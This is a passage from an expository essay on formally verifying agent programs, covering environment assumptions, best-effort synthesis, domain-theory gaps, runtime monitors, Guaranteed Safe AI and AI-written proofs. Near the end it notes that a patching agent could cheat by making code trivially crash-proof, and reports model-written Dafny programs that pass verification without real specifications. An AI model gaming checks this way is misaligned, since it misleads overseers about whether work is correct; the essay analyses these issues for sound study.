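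Bloem and colleagues also give an example in which the system causes the assumption to fail by doing nothing. The system must grant each request at the next step, on the assumption that requests keep coming and nobody repeats a request before getting a grant. If the system never grants anything, users must either repeat their request or stop asking after the first one. Either one breaks the assumption, so the system meets its specification.

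One safeguard is to allow only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the agent does. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls these ensurable. To check an assumption, we can swap the roles and look for an environment strategy that makes it true against every agent. Fairness passes because a program that keeps chopping can't stop a chop from eventually hitting, and a program that stops chopping doesn't make fairness false. The assumption about the axe fails, so the modeller should rewrite it, perhaps to assume that ordinary chopping never breaks the axe. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, and it will exclude some assumptions that a modeller has good reason to make.

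A program can also exploit an assumption that fails for reasons outside its control. In another of their examples, a flight control system must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st arrives, the assumption is false, so the implication is true whatever the system does, and the system may stop serving any planes at all. They want a system to do three things the implication doesn't require: meet its guarantees as well as possible even then, keep trying where success isn't certain, and help the environment satisfy the assumption where it can.

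An algorithm can compute the assumptions instead of leaving them to the modeller. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) take a specification that no program can guarantee and compute an assumption that would make it achievable. Their algorithm first forbids as few of the environment's moves as possible, then requires fairness for some of the rest. If the tree's thickness has a finite limit, no moves need to be forbidden, and fairness about hits is enough. They show that finding the smallest set of fair moves is computationally hard, so they compute a set from which no move can be dropped.

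### Best-effort strategies

Sometimes no acceptable assumption about the environment makes the goal achievable, and ordinary synthesis then returns no strategy. The method in *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) still returns a best-effort strategy, which is one that no other strategy strictly dominates. Strategy σ₁ strictly dominates σ₂ if it achieves the goal in every environment where σ₂ does, and in at least one where σ₂ doesn't.

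The tree-chopping loop is best-effort, but it would not be if it gave up after three misses in a row. The two versions act identically until the third consecutive miss, so the loop fells the tree whenever the version that gives up does. If the axe misses three times and then hits, only the loop can succeed.

Equivalently, a strategy is best-effort if it does as well as possible from every history the agent might reach. A history is winning if the agent can force the goal from there, losing if the goal is out of reach, and pending otherwise. Suppose the agent can also try to fetch a chainsaw. The attempt may fail, but the chainsaw is certain to fell the tree once the agent has it. An agent with the chainsaw is in a winning history, so a best-effort strategy must use it and not go back to the axe.

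Best-effort strategies always exist, and if any strategy can force the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that do. Finding one is no harder in the worst case than ordinary synthesis, though both can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goal formula. The algorithm solves one game in which the environment is hostile and another in which it cooperates. The agent follows the first solution wherever that is sure to win, and the second everywhere else. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) adapts the method to planning problems and reports that the adapted version runs much faster on them than the general algorithm. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) extends the method to goals that come in several tiers.

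Assumptions need even more care here than in ordinary guarantees. Aminof and colleagues imagine the Star Wars droid C-3PO loading boxes onto a ship while hoping to be rescued. He can load at most 30 kilograms per step. His captors will dismantle him if he stops loading while boxes are waiting, or if he hasn't finished when the ship has to leave. If he sees Luke Skywalker, he is rescued two steps later. He can't guarantee his rescue, but he should clearly keep loading.

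Now suppose his goal is the implication "if these rules hold, I am rescued". Then no strategy that starts by loading dominates doing nothing on the first step, because in one possible environment 40 kilograms are waiting, the ship leaves early if C-3PO starts loading, and the captors ignore him if he is idle. Idleness satisfies the implication there because the captors have broken the rules. Aminof and colleagues avoid this by using the assumption that the rules hold to decide which environments count, and leaving it out of the goal.

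Best effort is still a weak standard. An agent that looks at the tree a thousand times between chops meets it, because the agent succeeds in some environment and no other strategy does better everywhere. Dominance also doesn't depend on how likely each environment is. If each of two strategies succeeds in an environment where the other fails, neither dominates, even if one of those environments is far more likely.

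### Computing strategies for Golog programs

In De Giacomo and Lespérance's theory, the environment reacts once to each action. But several outside events can occur between an agent's actions. For example, several people may leave dirty dishes around before a robot has moved. Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, divide a Golog program's actions into the agent's and the environment's, and allow any number of environment actions in a row. The agent chooses among its own actions but can't rule out any of the environment's. They assume that the environment eventually stops acting.

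No algorithm can decide for every Golog program whether a suitable strategy exists. Hofmann and Claßen restrict the programs and theories much as Claßen and colleagues did for verification. They allow more kinds of successor state axiom, but the facts that determine which objects an action affects must not depend on each other in a circle. These restrictions yield a finite graph. Each state in it records the remaining program, the effects so far, what the goal still requires, and which of finitely many classes the initial world belongs to. Their algorithm guesses a set of good final states and works backward to check that the agent can always reach one.

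They tested it on two robots. One is a variant of Claßen and colleagues' dish robot, which must eventually leave every room free of dirty dishes. The other moves boxes between shelves and may drop them, breaking any fragile objects inside unless it has added bubble wrap. The theory doesn't specify how many objects a box contains, so a single strategy has to work for any number.

| Task | Time to find a strategy |
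|---|---|
| 1 room, 1 dish | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 room, 2 dishes | 2.6 minutes |
| 3 rooms, 1 dish | 31 minutes |
| 2 rooms, 2 dishes | none found in 2 hours |
| 1 box | 12 seconds |
| 2 boxes | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| 3 boxes | none found in 4 hours |

The algorithm has trouble with the boxes partly because it considers every order of handling them, although the order doesn't matter. Hofmann had a similar problem when he added timing constraints, such as the time a camera needs to start. The method that covered arbitrary Golog programs did not scale well, so he developed a faster one that relies on simplifying assumptions.

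A strategy may also depend on facts the agent can't know. Hofmann and Claßen define a strategy as a function of both the actual world and the history, so a strategy could add bubble wrap only to boxes with fragile contents, even if the robot can't find out which those are. De Giacomo and Lespérance note that their own definition has the same problem when the initial state is uncertain. An agent that doesn't know which interpretation is the real one needs a single strategy that works in all of them, as when a treasure is behind one of two doors.

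Banihashemi and colleagues reduce the computation by planning with a simplified theory in which one action stands for a whole program in the detailed theory. They prove that a strong plan in the simplified theory can be turned into a strong plan in the detailed one, provided that the agent can always complete each simplified action. This theorem doesn't cover a simplified action that always removes one unit of the tree and is implemented as "chop until a chop hits", because against a hostile environment the agent can't be sure of completing even one such action. The original proof by induction would apply unchanged to the simplified theory, but the theorem wouldn't extend its guarantee to the detailed theory, where chops can miss.

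## When the domain theory is false or incomplete

The missed chops in the previous section could not make a proof misleading, because the domain theory listed *miss* as a possible reaction. A proof is more likely to mislead when something happens that the axioms rule out. Every domain theory omits some things, but only some omissions are harmful.

### Open facts and omitted causes

The tree theory D does not fix the initial thickness, and it doesn't mention the species of the tree either. Gaps like these are harmless because entailment is monotonic, meaning that adding axioms never removes a conclusion:

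if D ⊨ φ, then D ∪ {ψ} ⊨ φ

φ is true in every interpretation in which D is true, so it is true in every interpretation in which D and ψ are both true. If someone measures the tree and finds that it is 7 units thick, they can therefore add this to D, and the proof that the loop W fells the tree still stands. Leaving a fact open means that D has fewer theorems. For example, D does not entail that seven chops are enough. Anyone who tries to prove that will fail, and will see from the failure what they need to measure.

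Now suppose that the agent manages only one chop a day and looks at the tree the next morning, and that a standing tree grows back one unit overnight. We can treat the night as part of *look*. D has no axiom about nights, but it does not leave the matter open. Its successor state axiom covers every action, so D entails

*thickness*(*do*(*look*, s)) = *thickness*(s)

which is false of this tree. D still entails that W fells every tree, and there is no mistake in the proof. But a real tree of thickness 2 produces the run

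2, *chop*, 1, *look*, 2, *chop*, 1, *look*, 2, …

and never falls. W can fell only trees of thickness 1, which are down before the first night. Nothing in the proof would alert a reader to this, whereas an open fact at least makes some proof fail.

### Why the old proof does not survive

The obvious repair is to add the missing fact to D:

*thickness*(s) ≥ 1 → *thickness*(*do*(*look*, s)) = *thickness*(s) + 1

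This makes things worse because the enlarged theory is inconsistent. The tree is standing in S₀, so the thickness after one look would have to equal both *thickness*(S₀) and *thickness*(S₀) + 1. No interpretation makes the enlarged theory true, so it entails every sentence, including that the tree falls and that it never does.

The trouble is that a successor state axiom assumes that its list of causes is complete. A new cause therefore contradicts the axiom, and the modeller has to replace it:

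```
thickness(do(a, s)) = n  ≡
      (a = chop ∧ n = thickness(s) − 1)
    ∨ (a = look ∧ thickness(s) ≥ 1 ∧ n = thickness(s) + 1)
    ∨ (a ≠ chop ∧ ¬(a = look ∧ thickness(s) ≥ 1) ∧ n = thickness(s))
```

Call the new theory D′. Since D′ contradicts D, monotonicity gives no reason to think that a theorem of D is also a theorem of D′, so someone has to recheck each proof. The induction for W fails where it relied on the thickness staying at *n* during the look. In D′ the thickness rises to *n* + 1 whenever *n* is at least 1, so the program returns to the top of its loop with the tree as thick as it was the day before.

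Sometimes the conclusion is true even though the proof fails. If the tree grew back only every second night, two days of work would still remove one unit overall, and W would eventually fell it. Proving this requires a different measure, because the thickness no longer falls on every pass.

Someone who has thought of regrowth can turn the omitted cause into a fact that the theory leaves open. They add a fluent *Alive*, let the tree grow back only if it is alive, and include no axiom about whether it is. The resulting theory entails that W fells the tree if the tree is dead, but not that W fells it unconditionally. That conditional claim is true, and a forester can check it. This method works only for causes that someone has thought of.

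### The qualification problem

The precondition axioms have the same weakness. In D, a chop is possible if and only if the tree is standing. A real agent also needs a charged battery, an axe whose head is firmly attached, and room to swing it. McCarthy named this the qualification problem. *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. However long the list of conditions grows, someone can think of another.

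McCarthy's response was a form of reasoning called circumscription, which assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the stated facts. For the tree, we could write

*thickness*(s) ≥ 1 ∧ ¬*Blocked*(*chop*, s) → *Poss*(*chop*, s)

and assume that *Blocked* is false unless the theory implies otherwise. If someone later adds that the axe head is loose and that a loose head blocks chopping, the conclusion that the agent can chop disappears. Circumscription is therefore not monotonic. This makes it suitable for an agent that has to act before it has checked everything, since the agent can withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. It does not make a guarantee any safer, because the guarantee still depends on nothing else being in the way. D makes the same assumption when it uses "if and only if" in the precondition for chopping.

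### Smith's argument about models

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The moon had risen, and its surface was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York at the time, and nobody launched a counter-attack. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asks whether a proof that the system was correct would have prevented the false alarm. His argument that it would not can be set out in five steps:

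1. Designers write a program in terms of a model of the world, and every model leaves out most of the world. It has to, or nobody could reason with it.
2. The program's actions take place in the world itself, including the parts that the model leaves out.
3. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. The specification is written in terms of the same model.
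4. The proof therefore compares two descriptions with each other, and compares neither with the world.
5. Systems commonly fail because the model differs from the world in a way that matters.

Smith concludes that a program can be "proven correct" and still not do what its designers intended. He wanted computer scientists to replace the term "correctness" with "relative consistency". The model behind the Thule system did not include the moon. A specification written in that model's terms could not have mentioned the moon either, and the proof could have succeeded without anyone thinking of it.

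One of Smith's examples presents the qualification problem as a contract for a refrigerator that keeps its contents between 3 and 6 degrees. The refrigerator will fail if the buyer unplugs it, turns it upside down or runs a toaster inside it. In each case we would blame the use and not the refrigerator, but the contract doesn't define proper use, and no contract could do so completely. People use common sense to judge what counts as proper use, which a program or a proof checker can't do.

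Smith applies the same argument to simulated tests. A simulator also relies on a model, so a program that works only in the model can pass simulated tests, just as it can have a valid proof. Testing W on a simulated tree that never grows back would reveal nothing wrong with it. To test whether the model matches the world, someone has to use the program in its real setting, which nobody could do for some systems, such as the missile defences of Smith's day.

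The first four steps are hard to dispute. Smith recognises that the fifth depends on the domain. He thinks modelling works best where the relevant objects and relationships are regular and well defined, as with warehouse inventories or the flight paths of planes approaching an airport. He thinks it works worst where people negotiate, teach or learn. The argument shows that a proof alone can't rule out a mismatch, but not how likely a mismatch is.

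### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer drew a stronger conclusion. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that the success of verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". The mathematician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute that followed. As Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports, three critics summarised the argument in a way that Fetzer largely accepted:

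1. The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing how a program performs.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for an algorithm, which no machine can execute, but not for a program, which a machine can execute.
3. There is therefore little to gain and much to lose from trying to guarantee the reliability of programs.

The second step depends on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. We can prove things with certainty about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a running program is part of a physical system, and we can know what such a system will do only from experience, which is never certain. Fetzer thought the idea of program verification relies on an ambiguity between the two, because people prove something about the abstract object and then speak as if they had proved it about the machine.

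Smith is mainly concerned with the difference between the model and the surroundings in which a system acts, whereas Fetzer's objection would apply even to a program that multiplies two numbers and interacts with nothing outside its computer.

### What a proof about a model is worth

Bevier and two co-authors, who wrote the summary above, rejected the argument's first step. They regarded verification as a physical science that aims for highly accurate predictions rather than certainty. An electronic AND gate does not always behave like the logical operation it implements, but the difference is too small for Fetzer's objection to matter. They argued that if any such difference ruled out useful conclusions, it would rule out physics as well.

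The journal's editor invited Dobson and Randell to put the dispute into perspective. They thought the advocates of verification had oversold it, but they also accused Fetzer of confusing what makes a program behave correctly with what gives us reason to believe that it will. The electronics make the program behave as it does, while a proof is evidence that certain kinds of error are absent.

Barwise compares verification with the rest of applied mathematics. If the axioms are true of some part of the world, so are the theorems. There is usually no mathematical proof that the axioms are true, but there can be very good evidence. Barwise thinks the evidence is unusually good for computers, because people design them to behave like the model, but much worse for their surroundings. A model of a computer's environment may have to include what a user believes, wants and is physically able to do,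 and Barwise says that modelling the computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake" by comparison. He also says that many faults in released programs are failures to foresee a situation in which someone would use the program.

I find this the most convincing reply to Fetzer, but it strengthens Smith's argument, because an agent program is mostly about its surroundings.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, replies briefly to the claim that verification is impossible in principle. Ladkin points out that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", there is a one-step proof that any program meets it, including a program running on a real machine. For the tree, one such specification is "the tree falls or it does not", which W meets however the tree grows. This refutes the claim, but nobody needs to verify a program against a specification that every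 program meets.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's objection is valid only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary. People who verify software still test it. Gerwin Klein, who works on the verified operating-system kernel seL4, told Paulson that among the things that still need testing are code that the proof assumes is correct, kernel configurations that the proof doesn't cover, and the kernel's speed. The seL4 team also tests verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended. When researchers looked for faults in CompCert, a largely verified compiler for C, they found them in its unverified parts. Paulson takes this as evidence that proofs remove bugs from the code they cover.

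A proof also makes assumptions explicit, which helps reveal where the model differs from the world. Smith concedes that trying to prove a program correct forces its designers to set out their model fully, and that they often find errors as they do so. A reader of the proof for W can see that it assumes looking at the trunk doesn't change its thickness. Measuring the trunk one evening and again the next morning would refute that assumption. A tester who tried W only on saplings of thickness 1 would see it succeed every time and so wouldn't discover the error.

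But the proof can make explicit only the assumptions that its vocabulary can express. D has a term for thickness but none for nights or growth, so the assumption "the tree does not grow overnight" is not written down anywhere. It is implicit in the "if and only if" of the successor state axiom, and the reader has to ask whether anything the axiom leaves out could change the thickness. No measurement can settle that question for all possible causes.

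### Proving that the agent acts properly on its beliefs

One way to cope with a doubtful domain theory is to prove something that doesn't depend on it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, divide an autonomous system into three layers and use different methods for each. They test the hardware in real environments, analyse the continuous control software with mathematics and simulation, and use formal verification for the agent that makes the decisions. They prove the weaker claim from the first section, that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be bad.

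One of their case studies is a satellite that has to stay on a particular path. They cannot prove that it always will, because that would require assuming that nothing ever knocks it off. They divide the claim as follows:

- If the satellite leaves its path, it eventually recognises that it has. This is a claim about the sensors, and engineers have to establish it.
- If the agent believes it is off the path, it eventually intends to return. This is a claim about the agent's program, and they proved it with Agent Java PathFinder.

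Write □ for "at every future moment", ♦ for "at some future moment", B for "the agent believes", I for "the agent intends" and A for "the agent performs". The second claim is then

□( B ¬*on_path* → ♦ I *on_path* )

They also proved a conditional result about success:

```
   □( A go_to_path → ♦ B on_path )
 ∧ □( A maintain_path → ( B on_path → □ B on_path ) )
 →  ♦□ B on_path
```

The first line is the assumption that whenever the agent uses its path planner, it eventually believes that it has reached the path. The second is that once the agent believes it is on a path and maintains that path, it never stops believing this. If both are true, the satellite eventually comes to believe that it is on its path and continues to believe it forever. Evidence for the two assumptions has to come from a separate analysis of the control system, because the agent's proof does not include one.

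When thruster faults that nobody can repair were allowed for, it could no longer be proved that the satellite's agent eventually believes permanently that it is on the path. It could still be proved that the agent either eventually reaches this permanent belief or believes that it has told ground control about a problem. A failed proof attempt also revealed a bug. If a broken fuel line had pushed the satellite off its path and a message then asked it to move somewhere else, the agent could try to go to two places at once.

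Theorems about what an agent does given its beliefs remain true when the domain theory omits a cause, because they don't claim that the agent achieves its goal. If the tree regrows, the agent still chops whenever it believes the tree is standing, even though it will chop forever. The Thule system could have passed a similar check, since it mistook the moon's echo for missiles and reported missiles.

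Fisher and colleagues defend the weaker standard by comparing the agent with a human pilot. People who certify aircraft usually assume, without further analysis, that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the plane safe. With an agent, they can check that assumption. The comparison seems fair but limited, because a pilot may start to doubt an instrument whose readings no longer make sense, while an agent does this only if someone has programmed it to.

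### Checking assumptions during the run

Another response is to keep the assumptions but watch for signs that they have failed. Dennis and colleagues warn that when a model checker explores an agent together with a model of its environment, that model can contain assumptions about the real world that even the people who wrote it may not notice. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) have the user write the assumptions down separately. From that text they generate both the environment model and a monitor that checks the real environment against the assumptions during the run. Checking a run against a stated property is called runtime verification.

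The assumptions come in three forms:

- **When.** The agent has one belief only while it has another.
- **Before.** One belief or action has to come earlier than a certain belief.
- **Cause.** A certain action always produces a certain belief.

Software translates these into a formal description of the permitted sequences of events. The monitor tracks the current position in that description. Each time the agent gains or loses a belief from its sensors, or performs an action, the monitor checks whether the description allows that event next, and reports a violation if it doesn't.

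Ferrando and colleagues tried the method on a cruise control agent with four possible perceptions: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. They wanted to prove that once the agent has believed it is safe, it will always later believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. Without assumptions, the model checker had to allow every combination of perceptions at every moment. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated.

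| Example | Without assumptions | With assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 7,378 states, 12 minutes 7 seconds | 2,947 states, 4 minutes 33 seconds |
| Simulated Mars rover | ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 seconds |

This first version of the agent could override the driver, allowing acceleration only when it was safe. Ferrando and colleagues then removed that restriction. The property became false in the model without assumptions, because a driver who keeps accelerating in a dangerous situation prevents the car from ever braking, but it remained true in the model with assumptions. The model checker therefore verified an agent that could crash, and the agent did crash in the simulator when the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions. The monitor reported a violation when the unsafe acceleration began.

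One assumption in the rover example was that the command to open the mast always leads the agent to believe that the mast is open. When the researchers made the mast fail, the monitor reported a violation only when the rover's next event was a command to turn its wheels, because the only event permitted at that point was the belief that the mast was open.

The monitors took an average of 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 for the rover. Their time per event and memory use did not grow noticeably over runs of up to 500 events.

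A violation means that the system has left the conditions under which the proof applies. During development, the programmers can correct the assumption and verify the agent again. After deployment, the system can hand control to a person or switch to a failsafe. But a violation may be harmless. For example, a driver who presses both pedals at once may break an assumption without causing a crash. Ferrando and colleagues leave telling harmless violations from serious ones to later work. They had also not yet proved that the generated environment models behave exactly as the written assumptions require.

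### Which assumptions a monitor can check

A monitor can report a violation only if some finite part of the run reveals it. It can check the assumption that the axe never misses more than three times in a row, because a fourth consecutive miss violates it, provided that the agent can tell a miss from a hit. It cannot check the fairness assumption that a hit eventually comes, because even after a million misses the next chop might hit.

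With the regrowing tree, as with the steel lamp post from the first section, the agent cannot detect from any number of "standing" readings that something is wrong unless the theory limits the tree's thickness. If the limit is 10 units, the agent can infer from a tenth "standing" reading that some assumption is false, but not which one. The tree may have grown back, it may have been thicker than 10 units, or the object may be a lamp post.

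We can build this check into the program:

```
count := 0
repeat
    chop
    look
    count := count + 1
until the tree is down or count = 10
if the tree is standing, tell the owner
```

On every run, either the tree comes down or the owner hears that it hasn't. The proof assumes only that the agent can always chop a standing tree, that *look* is accurate and that the message reaches the owner. It needs no axiom about how chopping affects the thickness. Since the program stops after at most ten passes, the guarantee also holds for the tree that grows back and the lamp post. It is weaker than the original guarantee, much like the satellite's guarantee to stay on its path or report a problem, but its proof assumes less.

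### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed applying this kind of reasoning to advanced AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the tree example, D is the world model, the goal formula is the specification, and the induction is the proof a verifier would have to find. The proposal also allows guarantees that the probability of harm is below some limit.

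The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for most of what such a system might do. Smith's and Barwise's earlier arguments apply here, because an AI system that deals with people acts in the kind of setting they considered hardest to model. In a later version of the objection, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson writes that complete discrete mathematical models of complex physical systems do not exist. A more powerful verifier would not help, since it would only find proofs faster from whatever world model it had.

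One reply is that the world model does not have to be complete. It can leave facts open and allow behaviour that never occurs. This reduces what can be proved, but it does not make any theorem false. If a model allows the tree to grow back by any amount on any night, there is no proof that W succeeds, but there is still one for the program that reports to the owner. A world model for a narrow task can also be much simpler than a model of everything, and a monitor can check the assumptions that remain.

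The reply is right about open facts, and the cruise control example supports it. Under the model without assumptions, the agent that later crashed could not be proved to achieve its goal, which was the correct result. But that model allowed only for combinations of four perceptions that somebody had already listed. Similarly, a model of radar echoes could have included every possible pattern of missiles and still left out the moon. In addition, few useful programs can be proved to achieve their goals in a model that allows nearly anything. The proposal is therefore most plausible for tasks that people already model well, such as controlling a machine whose physics engineers understand, and least plausible for an agent that has to deal with whatever people ask of it.

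## Whether the formal goal captures what was wanted

Suppose every axiom in D is true of the owner's tree, so it doesn't grow back overnight and each chop removes a unit. Suppose also that a machine has checked the proof. The owner may still be unhappy with the result, because the proof concerns the formula someone wrote down as the goal, which may not match what the owner wanted.

### Three defective goals for the tree

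The goal so far has been *thickness*(s) = 0. Suppose the modeller gets one sign wrong and writes

*Goal*(s) ≡ *thickness*(s) ≥ 0

The goal formula is true in every situation the agent can reach, because a chop is possible only on a standing tree. The loop W is therefore totally correct for this goal, but so is a program that stops without doing anything. The mistake is easy to miss because the formula, unlike a logical truth such as "the tree falls or it does not", takes an induction over the agent's actions to prove, which makes the proof look substantial.

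A goal can also cover only the easy cases:

*Goal*(s) ≡ ( *thickness*(S₀) ≤ 3 → *thickness*(s) = 0 )

Three copies of "if *thickness* > 0 then (*chop* ; *look*)" achieve this goal. On a tree of thickness 5 they leave two units standing, but the goal is still true because its condition is false. Such a theorem does no harm if everyone who relies on it knows about the condition, but it misleads people when someone reports that the program is verified without mentioning the condition. With the condition *thickness*(S₀) ≤ 0, the theorem would cover no tree that D allows.

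Even the original goal is defective if the tree stands next to a house. W may bring the tree down through the roof, and the proof is still valid. The owner didn't mention the house because nobody would want that. D has no vocabulary for the requirement, so the modeller has to add some. Let *OnHouse*(s) mean that the tree has fallen on the house, and let *Leans* mean that it leans that way:

```
¬OnHouse(S0)

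OnHouse(do(a, s))  ≡  OnHouse(s)
                      ∨ (a = chop ∧ thickness(s) = 1 ∧ Leans)

Goal(s)            ≡  thickness(s) = 0 ∧ ¬OnHouse(s)
```

The axiom about regrowth in the previous section contradicted D, but these axioms don't, so it is still a theorem that W brings the thickness to 0. The owner needs a stronger theorem that also covers the house. An attempt to prove it fails at the last chop, because the axioms leave open which way the tree leans. The modeller then knows that the agent has to find out which way it leans, or pull it away from the house with a rope. But the modeller attempts this proof only if somebody has thought of the house, and the owner would also mind about the neighbour's fence and the power line.

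### AI-written proofs of ordinary software

Choosing the right goal used to be a small part of the work of verification. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seL4 kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. In 2026, AI systems greatly reduced the work of writing the proofs.

In October, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem. Nobody wrote new specifications for the libraries, because they already had fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that feed random bytes to a library to see whether it crashes. Lim and colleagues describe how the method turns each harness into a theorem:

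1. A compiler combines the harness and the library into one executable for a RISC-V processor, with added checks that make an invalid memory access crash the program.
2. Software combines the executable with a formal description of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof of that statement for the proof assistant Rocq, which checks it.
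4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the process starts again with the patched code.

A fuzz test tries some inputs, while the theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes, along with every memory layout and operating system response that the model allows. If the harness also checks another property, such as whether decompressing a compressed file restores the original, the theorem covers that too. Claude produced proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes and would probably have escaped fuzzing. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the journalist Tom Smith (2026) puts the total at 180 million in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

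An agent allowed to patch the program could cheat by making it trivially unable to crash. The developers therefore penalise patches, give extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audit a log of every patch.

The proofs cover only single-threaded, statically linked programs on a model of one kind of processor, and a language model needs many tokens to generate them. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about a whole program for x86 processors, which are more common.

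Lim and colleagues see a more serious limitation in the harnesses, which typically make one fixed series of calls to the library. They illustrate this with a small invented library for reading data in pieces. Its harness opens a stream, requests 64 bytes in a single read, and closes the stream. The library wrongly limits each read to the total length of the stream instead of the part that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness never reads twice, so the theorem about it is true despite the bug. Like the tree goal, this theorem covers only easy cases, but here a reader could easily miss that.

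Their remedy is a harness that decodes its input into any legal series of calls, so that a proof covers every program that uses the library properly. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges. Proving them is harder, because the series of calls can be arbitrarily long and the library's state carries over between calls.

In November, Google DeepMind announced proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The specification had to express security goals, which no fuzz harness contains. One goal is that somebody who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and another is that a conversation becomes secure again after such a theft. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account that researchers worked with AI models to translate the goals into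 formal statements and that human experts reviewed every statement. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the unmodified machine code, which the proof assistant Lean checked.

These proofs are also limited in scope. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that they cover a test program for one-to-one messaging rather than all of libsignal. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps and key generation among the unverified parts.

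Both projects concern ordinary software, not agents that pursue goals in an environment. In Anthropic's proofs, the software's surroundings are a processor and an operating system. A similar theorem about the tree program would be that its compiled code never crashes, whatever the camera returns, which would be worth knowing but would include nothing about the tree.

### What "verified" can mean

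Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, remarks that people mean lots of different things when they call something formally verified. The differences matter most when an AI model writes the specification along with the program and the proof. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three questions that a single figure for "verified" programs runs together:

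- Does the verifier accept the program?
- Does the claim that the verifier checked refer to the specification?
- Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer uses an "ensures" clause, such as "ensures *thickness* = 0", to specify what a piece of code must achieve. Without this clause, the verifier still checks that the program is well formed and terminates, but it doesn't check the program's result.

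The first experiment reproduced another group's pipeline, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, made ten attempts at each problem. The first of the three problem sets, HumanEval, contains 164 short Python tasks.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
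| Of those, with any "ensures" clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of those accepted, with a clause that names a predicate or function from the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Of the 1,625 accepted attempts on HumanEval, only about 30 had a proof tied to the specification in this way. Nearly 95 per cent had no "ensures" clause. The pipeline's example prompt contains a program with no such clause, followed by a few sample tests, and the model copied that form. Dafny assumes the results of those tests during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness, and they don't blame the pipeline.

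They also warn against reading the 1.9 per cent as the share of proofs with any content. Their check rejects a meaningful clause such as "the result is twice *x*" if it spells out the condition without naming a predicate from the specification, and it accepts a predicate that is true of everything. 92.6 per cent of the attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but in most cases there was no proof that the program did what the task required.

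The second experiment used Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline, which rejects any component that doesn't refer to the specification. They had added this rule after an internal audit found that about 27 per cent of the components the verifier had accepted lacked such a reference. In the experiment, the final programs were in Rust, and every component had to be verified. On the MBPP-Rust benchmark, 1,080 programs met this standard, but 124 of them (11.48 per cent) failed hidden tests. On part of VeriContest, a harder benchmark, 229 of 1,545 (14.82 per cent) failed.

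This can happen when the predicate is too weak. In one of their illustrations, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the predicate *MaxCorrect* requires only that the result is at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. This is the same mistake as writing *thickness* ≥ 0 for the tree.

A program could also fail because of an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that runs the tests, or in the tests themselves, rather than because of a weak specification. Vempaty and colleagues did not measure how often each of these was responsible, so the two percentages show that verified programs can fail to do what the user wanted, but not how many did so because the specification was wrong. All their main results also come from one model.

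### Proofs that nobody reads

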